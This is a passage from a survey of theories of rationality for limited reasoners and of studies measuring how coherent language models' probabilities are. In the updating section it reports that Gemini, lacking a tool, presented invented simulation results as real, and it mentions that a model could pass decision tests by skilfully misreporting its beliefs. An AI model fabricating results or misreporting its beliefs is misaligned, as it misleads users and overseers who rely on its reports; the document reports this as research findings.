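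The criterion can also be too strict. An agent with a calculator might price every true equation between sums of whole numbers at exactly 1 from the start. On day n, a trader can write down a true equation with more than n characters and sell n tickets on it for 1 each. The theorem prover has output only shorter sentences, so a world in which the equation is false is still plausible, and the trader has gained n in that world. It has lost nothing in worlds where the equation is true. The trader therefore counts as exploiting the agent, although every ticket will pay 1 and the trader will never make any money. Judging bets by every plausible world makes sense for a limited reasoner, which generally can't tell which of those worlds are impossible. But when the agent has a reliable source of knowledge besides the theorem prover, the criterion penalizes it for setting correct prices before the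 theorem prover has confirmed them.

### What an impractical standard is for

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that logical inductors are of no practical use as they stand. They compare the theory to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s account of prediction, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. No program can do this, but statistics and machine learning commonly use the basic idea of consulting many experts and giving more weight to those who predict well. In logical induction, experts can contribute just by finding inconsistencies in the combined opinion, without predicting anything themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that this will eventually lead to practical methods too, and suggest that logical inductors can already replace the logically omniscient agents in models from economics and game theory.

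A decade later, the theory still has this role. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. The survey states the criterion in its original form, with polynomial-time traders and unlimited time.

The comparison with Solomonoff supports logical induction as an account of what a limited reasoner should move towards. Logical induction is less useful to an agent that must decide today what to pay for a ticket on A. If the agent's credences are 0.6 and 0.5, the criterion implies that it can't keep them forever, but doesn't determine how bad they are now or which one to change first. The algorithm also brings in traders in a fixed order, whether or not their patterns have anything to do with A, while an agent with a deadline has to use its limited time on the questions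 that could change its decision.

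## Rational choice with limited computation

An agent has to think to work out which questions could change a decision, and think more to work out how long to spend on that. This regress problem affects any theory that requires an agent to think for the right length of time before each choice.

Standard decision theory does not solve the problem of choosing rationally with limited computation. In an exercise from *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent can turn left, turn right, or first calculate the expected utility of each turn and take the better one. Calculating takes effort and still leads to one of the two turns. For a logically omniscient agent, which already knows the result, it is always worse than simply taking the better turn, so under the theory thinking is never the best option. The theory also sets a standard only for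 acts, which an agent may meet with little effort through habits, plans or rules of thumb, but it doesn't explain how a limited agent should acquire good habits.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of choice that fits the information and computing power organisms have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that a rational agent maximizes expected utility after taking into account the resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that if the agent applies this rule to each decision separately, the regress remains, because the agent would have to find the best sequence of computations before carrying it out, which is often harder than the original problem.

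### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian instead ask which program the agent should run. Given a machine M and an environment E, a program is bounded-optimal if it has the highest value of

V(l, M, E)

among all programs l that M can run. V is the expected utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E, including the effects of any delay. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison covers only programs the machine can run. For tournament chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2²⁶) possible programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results. A program that searches every line of play to the end would lose on time.

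This stops the regress because the program doesn't have to justify its own computation. It may contain steps that decide how long to compute, but only if they improve its results. The designer still has to find the program, which is hard in general, and Russell and Subramanian solve only simple cases.

One of these is a machine that must sort each letter before the next one arrives. It has several rules for reading addresses, each with a running time and an expected quality, and uses the best answer it has when the time is up. Suppose three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should run only the 7-second rule. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time up to 10 seconds, that rule has an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule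 has an expected quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### A best program with incoherent credences

The same approach shows how incoherent credences can belong to the best available program. Suppose a machine receives offers of tickets on a great variety of claims, too many to store an answer for each. Half the offers are for tickets on claims like A, which are true 55% of the time, and half are for tickets on their negations. Each ticket pays 1 if it wins, prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the machine buys whenever the price is no higher than its credence. It can run two programs:

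- The quick program reads the claim on the ticket once. It gives A a credence of 0.6 and not-A a credence of 0.5.
- The careful program also reads the negation of the claim and averages the two results. It gives A 0.55 and not-A 0.45, but the second reading costs 0.01 in lost time.

A program with credence x in a claim that is true with frequency p earns an average profit of px − x²/2 per offer. The quick program earns 0.150 on A and 0.100 on not-A, for an average of 0.125. The careful program earns an average of 0.126, or 0.116 after subtracting the time cost. The quick program is therefore bounded-optimal, although its credences are incoherent.

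The result depends on who sells the tickets. Suppose some of the offers come from a bookmaker who knows the quick program and sells it tickets on A for 0.60 and on not-A for 0.50. The quick program loses an average of 0.05 per ticket, and the careful program refuses these offers. The careful program is better once the bookmaker makes more than about 18% of the offers.

### Reward minus the cost of computation

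Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to the human mind. In their theory, the best heuristic (mental strategy) for a situation is the one that maximizes

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

Computation takes time that a person could otherwise spend on later decisions. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, learning and cognitive development have already solved this optimization problem for most decisions, so a person can usually apply a ready-made rule instead of solving it themselves. They accept that these processes are limited too, and that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

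The theory can explain some puzzling behaviour. When people choose repeatedly between two options that give rewards at random, they usually pick each one about in proportion to how often it gives a reward, instead of always picking the better one. In 2014, Vul and colleagues tried to explain this by calculating how many mental simulations a limited agent should run before each choice. Suppose, for example, that each simulation points to the correct choice with probability 0.7 and that the agent follows the majority of its simulations. A correct choice is worth 1, and each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05.

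| Simulations | Chance of a correct choice | Value after costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The agent does best with a single simulation. If it faces the same choice twice, it will contradict itself 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An agent can therefore give varying answers in the same setting while following the best strategy available.

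The evidence that people are resource-rational is mixed. When people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, for example, they gather more evidence than would maximize their rate of reward. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the theory as a method for building models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging people.

### Choosing an algorithm and paying for it

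Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, model an agent that chooses an algorithm M, formally a Turing machine. The expected utility of M is

the sum, over states s and inputs t, of Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, output of M, complexity of M).

The complexity can be the running time, the memory used, the size of the program or even the difficulty of finding it.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass 2014) gives an example in which someone is asked whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000, and declining to answer earns 1. In traditional game theory, the best choice is to work out the answer, however large the number is. If the effort of computing is counted against the payoff, declining is better for large numbers, since a correct answer earns only 1 dollar more than declining. Guessing is better than declining only for someone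 whose credence in the guess is above about 0.999.

To represent doubt about whether a number is prime, Halpern and Pass include mathematically impossible states, in which a composite number counts as prime. They treat doubt about running times in the same way. This lets them value information that only saves computation. Suppose a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a secret worth a million dollars, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Learning the first 20 digits raises the agent's expected gain from about 1 dollar to a million, though the usual calculation gives those digits no value because they reveal nothing about the secret.

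The model also allows two rational people given the same evidence to reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the early evidence favours one view and the later evidence more strongly favours the other. If reading takes effort, someone who already leaned towards the first view may become confident enough to stop early, while someone who leaned the other way reads it all.

Halpern and Pass don't solve the regress problem, because they assume the agent already knows which algorithm is best. They consider this appropriate for agents with long experience of a task. The agent must also choose before it sees the input. If it could choose an algorithm for one known input, the correct algorithm that uses the least computation would just print the answer. In a theory of this kind, the agent therefore has to judge an algorithm over a range of inputs.

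Game theory also gives different results when players lose points for using computation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under standard theory, rational players who know the number of rounds defect in all of them. Both defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before can't earn any reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. But a player who wants to defect only in the last round has to keep count. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, a gain of 2. If there are 100 rounds and each is worth 5% less than the one before, that gain in the last round is worth only about 0.01 points at the start. Even a small deduction for memory then makes "tit for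 tat" (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching strategies.

Other games may have no equilibrium if computation reduces a player's utility. If randomizing in rock-paper-scissors reduces utility more than playing a fixed move does, a player who randomizes can always do better by switching to some fixed move, but every fixed move loses to another one.

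### Learning which recommendations to trust

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider what an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. Suppose an agent can choose either a certain payment of 0.6 or a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi. Under standard theory, the agent should compute the digit first. No real agent could do this, and a sensible one would take the 0.6.

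In each round, the agent sees a finite list of options, chooses one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what the other options would have paid. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

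1. No overestimation. In the long run, its average estimate does not exceed its average reward.
2. Coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over these tests, must fall without limit as measured in the rounds when it promises more.

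Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and if it always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more than its estimate. Together, the conditions require the agent's estimates to be at least as high as any promise that proves reliable, and its rewards not to fall short of those estimates.

The promises are necessary because the agent tests different hypotheses in different rounds. Suppose that in each round it can take one of several amounts of money. If it tests the rule "take the largest" mainly when all the amounts are small, and a worse rule when they are large, the worse rule may earn more on average. The agent avoids favoring the worse rule for this reason by comparing each reward with the promise for that round.

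### A short run

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by running an auction each round. Every hypothesis has a budget and receives a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, but the total allowance given to all hypotheses per round shrinks towards zero. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

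Suppose the agent can take either a safe payment of 0.5 or a ticket that pays 1 or 0. Hypothesis T recommends the ticket and promises 0.9, and hypothesis S recommends the safe payment and promises 0.5. Both hypotheses start with a budget of 1 and receive an allowance of 0.2/t in round t.

| Round | Bid of T | Bid of S | Choice | Reward | Budget of T afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
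| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | ticket | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | safe | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | safe | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 | safe | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.50 | ticket | 1 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.50 | ticket | 0 | 0.17 |

T's record is now −0.9 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −1.7. Its allowances don't bring its bid above 0.5 again until round 34, so the agent takes the safe payment until then. Over the first six rounds, the agent's estimates exceeded its rewards by an average of 0.22. By round 33 the average is down to 0.04, because the safe payment always matches S's promise.

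The same mechanism works in general. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the starting budgets plus the allowances, and this bound, averaged over rounds, shrinks to zero. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, its budget must be too small to bid what it promises. Since its allowances add up without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

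### What these agents learn

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent exists for any set of hypotheses that a program can list and that all run within a common time bound. The agent's running time exceeds that bound only by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. This makes it much faster than the known algorithm for logical induction, which is too slow to use. But the agent can't run within the same bound as its hypotheses. If it could, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice each time, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

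If one option always guarantees some reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. This protects the agent from bookmakers. Suppose someone keeps offering it tickets on A and not-A for a total of 1.10. On a scale where 0.5 means no gain or loss, buying the pair gives a reward of 0.4 and refusing gives 0.5. A hypothesis that selects refusal and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always right, so the agent learns to refuse in nearly every round.

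The agent also learns to value unpredictable options correctly. If the tickets in the short run pay 60% of the time and no efficient method can predict which ones, a hypothesis that recommends them and promises 0.59 gains an average of 0.01 per test. The hypothesis's record therefore can't fall without limit, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.59. The agent's average reward must match those estimates. The same argument works for any promise below 0.6. The agent therefore learns, like a logical inductor, to treat remote digits of pi as random, if they are as unpredictable as they seem.

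In some decisions, an option's reward depends on which option the agent chooses. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its choice in advance and would therefore prefer whichever option it did not choose, which is a contradiction. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because hypotheses that recommend the second never receive any reward.

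A common alternative is to minimize regret, the difference between the agent's reward and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can reduce the agent's actual reward. In one of their examples, an agent that always chooses the first option earns 0.75 but would have earned 1 from the second, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always chooses the second option earns 0.25 and would have earned no more from the first, so it has no regret. An agent that minimizes regret therefore chooses the second option and earns 0.25 instead of 0.75.

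When two of these agents play a game against each other, each eventually earns at least what it could guarantee by always making the same move. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this guaranteed amount, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to playing it.

Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each cares only about its reward in the current round. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 0.8, mutual defection pays 0.2, and defecting against a cooperator pays 1. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.9, the agent must test it by defecting in some rounds. In the construction that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the other agent also defects in those rounds, so the agent earns only 0.2 and the hypothesis's record gets worse. But other pairs of agents end up defecting almost all the time, so the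 theorem doesn't imply that agents will cooperate.

### Does rationality require consistency?

The four theories treat the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A differently:

| Theory | When the credences are a fault |
| --- | --- |
| Bounded optimality | When the machine could run a program that earns more |
| Resource rationality | When the benefit of removing the conflict exceeds the cost |
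| Halpern and Pass | When the agent uses them to choose its algorithm, but not when the algorithm merely outputs them |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Never in themselves, but they can't go on reducing the agent's average reward below what it could easily guarantee |

Bounded optimality and resource rationality thus favor consistency when it improves the agent's performance. Halpern and Pass require consistency at one level, because their agent uses a single probability distribution to compare algorithms. Adding impossible states doesn't relax this requirement, since a number is either prime or not prime in each of them. The agent therefore needs coherent credences about what every algorithm will output and how long it will take, which seems no easier than having coherent credences about anything else.

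Bounded inductive rationality does not require consistency, since the agent estimates only its own reward and needs no credence in A. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also guarantee coherence properties like those the trader criterion guarantees for logical inductors. All four theories differ from sum-of-squares rationality, which requires as much consistency as the agent can efficiently check, and from decision rules that minimize inconsistency for its own sake.

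Incoherence is sometimes worth tolerating, but it doesn't follow that most of a limited reasoner's inconsistencies are. *Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) models someone who can combine only a few facts at once. In its example, an investor must decide whether to take a 400,000-dollar capital gain this year or next. Five facts about the investor's income and the tax rules together imply that waiting reduces the total tax from 160,000 dollars to 155,000. But an investor who notices only that the basic tax rate on the gain is the same in both years may conclude that timing doesn't matter, and lose 5,000 dollars by skipping a short calculation. People who extrapolate like this can form inconsistent beliefs without noticing. In the model, deleting beliefs that no longer fit resolves only some of these conflicts, and can make the person's thinking go in circles.

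### Do these theories rule anything out?

If an agent is rational whenever it does what is best given its costs, a theorist can defend any behaviour by choosing suitable costs. Halpern and Pass acknowledge in *Algorithmic Rationality* that any strategy a machine can compute becomes the best choice if all the others are assigned a high enough cost. They reply that people do keep to strategies they know aren't optimal, because switching takes effort. This shows that such costs exist, but not that they explain any particular case.

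*A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) gives a better reply. It accepts that no evidence could refute the claim that people are rational relative to some set of constraints, but argues that researchers can test claims about which constraints people have, and should start with as few as possible. A single mistake in probability refutes the hypothesis that someone is ideally rational, but no run of correct answers refutes the hypothesis that they have some limit, since the limit might appear only in harder problems. A researcher who starts by assuming a limit may therefore never discover that it doesn't exist. A researcher who starts by assuming ideal rationality, and adds constraints only when the data require them, will eventually reach the truth and stay there, if the constraints can be put in a suitable order.

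This ordering applies only when one set of constraints contains another, so it doesn't determine whether a short memory or limited energy is the simpler explanation. The guarantee also holds only in the long run.

Bounded inductive rationality has no cost function to adjust. But like logical induction, it constrains an agent only in the long run, so no finite record of choices can violate it.

Theories that assign a cost to computation can make testable predictions if that cost stays fixed while something else changes, such as the stakes. In the example of the two programs, a second reading costs 0.01 and raises the average profit by 0.00125, so the machine should read only once. If tickets pay 10 instead of 1 and prices rise to match, the second reading adds 0.0125, which is more than it costs. An agent whose incoherence results from saving effort should therefore become more coherent as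 the stakes rise. If its credences remain 0.6 and 0.5 however much is at stake, the cost of a second reading doesn't explain them.

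## How coherent the probabilities of language models are

The examples so far simply stipulated the agent's credences. With a language model, someone has to find them first. The model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), giving every possible next token a probability and usually drawing one at random. There are at least four ways to get a credence from it:

- Ask for a number, and take the number that the model writes.
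- Ask a yes-or-no question, and take the probability that the model gives to "yes" as its first token.
- Offer the model a choice, and infer the credence from what it chooses.
- Train a probe, a small program that reads the credence from the model's internal activity.

### Stated numbers and token probabilities

The first two methods can give conflicting results for the same model. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 short texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. For each label, the model was asked whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two token probabilities added up to about 0.74 on average instead of 1, and the two written numbers to about 1.05. On average, a bookmaker would profit by buying both tickets from the model at its token probabilities, or by selling it both at its written numbers.

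The token probabilities favoured "no" for both a claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The written numbers favoured "no" for both in only 10 pairs, but favoured "yes" for both in 47.

A token probability measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with "yes", which depends partly on how it tends to phrase things. Such habits also affect written probabilities, because models write some numbers more often than others. Qwen's 960 written answers contained only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. Li and colleagues conclude that part of the incoherence they found comes from the method of reading the probabilities rather than from the model's underlying judgment.

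### Stated beliefs and actions

The probability a model states may also have little to do with how it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate chat, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Inferring a credence from a choice normally requires knowing how the agent values the outcomes, and nobody knows how much weight a language model gives to a missed diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues therefore devised two tests that work whatever the model's values are.

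One test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it uses to make a diagnosis. Suppose a model assigns a 0.3 probability of a condition to every patient in two groups, but diagnoses it in one group and rules it out in the other. If the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often, its decisions used information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% for GPT-5 at high effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

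The other test checks whether a model's choices follow its stated probabilities. As the probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that are relatively better if the patient is ill. The models clearly did this in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way. In the remaining one, Llama on children with fever, the choices moved the wrong way.

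If a model passes both tests, a nearly rational agent that actually held the credences the model stated could have made the same choices. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could also pass by misreporting its beliefs skilfully enough.

Passing the decision tests doesn't require coherence either. An agent can act faithfully on credences that don't fit together, as the agent with 0.6 and 0.5 does when it buys both tickets. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated probability of illness matched the average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact about the patient. The models typically missed by much more than a simple statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this check.

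### Readings from inside the model

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes on 12 models to estimate the probability that each statement was true, false or neither. They then tested whether the probabilities for a claim P, another claim x and the sentence "Given x, P" could all come from one distribution. The probabilities rarely fitted exactly, but small changes were usually enough to make them fit. The median adjustment ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects. However, a probe learns from examples that people have labelled as true or false. Yamin and colleagues note that this brings in outside information, so some of the coherence may come from the probe rather than the model.

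Dies and colleagues also found that a model's credence in a claim doesn't fully predict how the model will behave. A model may assign the same probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. They define a belief's stability as the share of claims the model can assume without losing the belief, counting only other claims it doesn't reject. In 83% of model and subject combinations, less stable beliefs changed more when a user repeatedly challenged them, even among beliefs with the same probability.

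### Separate chats and a single chat

Coherence also depends on whether the model can see its earlier answers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* describes a test with 30 sets of linked forecasting questions. Ten sets covered an event and its opposite, ten one event in two wordings, and ten six thresholds, each harder to reach than the last.

When each question had its own chat, more than half of the sets of linked questions allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a probability of 0.50 that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and 0.55 that someone who was not a Democrat would win. When the questions in a set followed one another in the same chat, the share of sets that allowed a Dutch book fell to 10% for Gemini and to one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

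The high rates across separate chats are partly due to strict scoring, which counted any violation, however small, even if only one pair of thresholds was in the wrong order. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" some postal voting rules, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. None of this explains the difference between the two settings, because the questions were the same in both.

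The models have evidently learned that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. But agreement within a chat may not reflect a sound or stable estimate. A model that has just written 0.50 for an event can write 0.50 for its opposite without reassessing the first number, and in a new chat it might start from 0.45.

### Updating on evidence

The same paper tested how well models learn. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from measurements, and the prompt supplied every probability it needed. After one measurement, the correct probability of the leading candidate was 0.967. Gemma gave 0.643 with its reasoning mode off, but worked through Bayes' rule and got 0.967 with it on.

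In a harder version, no formula gives the answer. Gemini recognized that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported invented results, assigning a probability of 0.85 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.26. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and got 0.27.

These closed problems don't require the model to judge how strong the evidence is. In a game of 20 Questions, the models had to make those judgments themselves, and the researchers compared the models' updated beliefs with what those judgments implied. Reasoning helped here too, but only Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent, for up to ten questions. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on four fixed hypotheses in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026).

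### The law of total probability

A more demanding test asks whether a model's answer to a question agrees with its answers to the parts of that question. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used the law of total probability:

P(X) = the sum, over all z, of P(z) × P(X | z).

In one example, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often each has been right before. The correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared its direct answer for the probability of closure with the value its other answers implied.

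The gap between the direct and implied answers is the difference in their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). For example, a direct answer of 0.6 and an implied answer of 0.5 are 0.41 apart. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Rewording noise | Correlation of gap with error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
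| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

For the two best models, the mean gap amounts to less than 2 percentage points.

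To separate lasting incoherence from unstable answers, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. If the gaps for one question are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable but doesn't lean either way. If they are 0.3 each time, asking again won't help. Even pure noise rarely averages out to exactly zero over three wordings, so Potash estimated its contribution from the differences between wordings and subtracted it. (The persistent gap is a root-mean-square, which gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the mean gap.)

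GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but most of GLM's gap is noise, which averaging several answers would reduce. Gemini's gap is much more persistent. These estimates rest on only 83 cases. The true figure for Opus could be as high as 0.14, and Potash could confidently detect a persistent gap only in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

The gaps were close to zero on the simpler problems when the prompt stated every number. They were largest when the prompt gave the evidence in words ("usually", "almost always") and the claim combined several smaller claims. Haiku's mean gap on such items was 0.80.

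In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, because the gap between the direct and implied answers can't exceed the sum of their errors. The gap is still useful, since anyone can calculate it without knowing the truth, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Like Joshua with his two credences of 0.2, someone repairing the conflict needs to know which number is wrong.

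Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, and within each model, question wordings that led to longer reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent.

### Why the audits seem to disagree

Potash found that the probabilities models gave to exhaustive possibilities almost always added up to about 1, even across separate calls, while *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that they often did not. One difference is that Potash's prompts contained the evidence, whereas the forecasting questions in the other paper required the model to recall and weigh what it knew about politics or markets. The forecasting test also used older models.

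The forecasting test also scores answers only yes or no, so it doesn't measure how incoherent they are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead measure incoherence by the guaranteed profit per unit of total stake, which is 0.05 in the running example but only 0.025 for Gemini's probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55. A model can therefore be open to a Dutch book on most questions and still be close to coherent.

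The findings on reasoning are also compatible, because *From Prompts to Posteriors* compares models with reasoning on and off, on problems that require a calculation, while Potash compares longer with shorter reasoning in models that all did some reasoning. Being able to do the calculation matters a great deal, but reasoning for longer doesn't seem to make separate answers agree. Li and colleagues tested Qwen with reasoning off, which may be part of why it did so badly. They cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

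A model can pass that simplest test and still fail others. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. The sum of its probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. People's probabilities similarly add up to about 1 for two possibilities and more than 1 for three or more.

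Asking questions together does not always help either. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, its answers were no more coherent than before. Perhaps this is because Jev gives all ten answers at once, whereas a model in a chat has its previous answers in its context.

### Explanations

Sampling is one explanation for this incoherence. Potash recounts that Zhu, Sanborn and Chater traced people's incoherent judgments to their reliance on small mental samples, and that Zhu and Griffiths found the same patterns in language models. If a model's answers were only noisy draws around one coherent set of credences, averaging them would remove the conflict. This account roughly fits GLM but not Gemini, DeepSeek or Haiku. More elaborate sampling theories allow some lasting errors, but a mechanism common to all models should bias them all in the same direction.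 Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its implied ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Potash therefore suspects that the errors come from how developers trained each model.

Another explanation is that the models' probabilities depend partly on how an event is described. If exactly one of three labels applies, "not the first" and "either the second or the third" describe the same event. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.06 on average, and Qwen's token probabilities by 0.11. People tend to find the second description, which lists the possibilities, more probable. Both models gave it the lower probability on average, so they weren't simply reproducing a human bias.

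*From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests that a model has no lasting representation of its beliefs that it can use in every chat. This explains why coherence improves so much within one chat. But the explanation is incomplete, because every chat uses the same trained network, and Dies and colleagues found fairly coherent credences when they probed inside such networks, at least about simple facts. Perhaps the models lack a record of the probability they last settled on.

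These explanations can all be true at once. The resulting pattern partly resembles fragmented belief, but the answers also vary within a single setting. In all seven of Potash's models, slight rewording produced noise larger than the persistent gap.

### Could a language model ever be ideally rational?

Simon Goldstein argued in a 2024 manuscript that language models can never be ideally rational. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors*, his reason is that the models sample the words they use to state their probabilities.

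Sampling can make a model's answers incoherent even when their averages are coherent. In the running example, suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.6 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and gives not-A 0.4 or 0.5 equally often. The averages, 0.55 and 0.45, add up to 1. But the answers from two separate chats add up to 1 only half the time, and otherwise to 1.1 or 0.9.

A user can remove the randomness by making the model always write its most likely answer. This doesn't ensure coherence, because the most likely answers for A and not-A may not sum to 1. If 0.6 is slightly more likely than 0.5 for A, and 0.5 is slightly more likely than 0.4 for not-A, the model will write 0.6 and 0.5 every time, which sum to 1.1. Averaging many answers works better in this case, but it treats the average, rather than a single answer, as the model's credence, and Potash found that some gaps remain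 after rewording.

Language models produce answers in a way that is prone to conflicts, so their probabilities aren't guaranteed to be coherent, but this doesn't determine how large the conflicts will be. Other limited reasoners also lack this guarantee. A model can avoid many of these conflicts by looking up its earlier answers or using a tool to calculate one probability from another.

### Training for consistency

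If incoherence comes from training, different training might reduce it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a training objective based on Dutch books. Training for calibration does not seem to be enough. TypeSafe, Jev's developer, says it trained the model for calibrated decisions, but Jev still overcounts three exclusive labels. Li and colleagues cite a study by Matta, Naphade and Zou in which methods that reduced calibration error could leave structural violations unchanged.

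*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious proposal, the Predictor that the AI safety organization LawZero is designing. The Predictor receives a context and a claim, and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, a broad prior distribution conditioned on a fixed set of data. The training loss must be zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Since the posterior is coherent, any incoherent set of answers has a positive loss. Training is meant to proceed by removing inconsistencies, an idea taken from Richardson's work on probabilistic dependency graphs.

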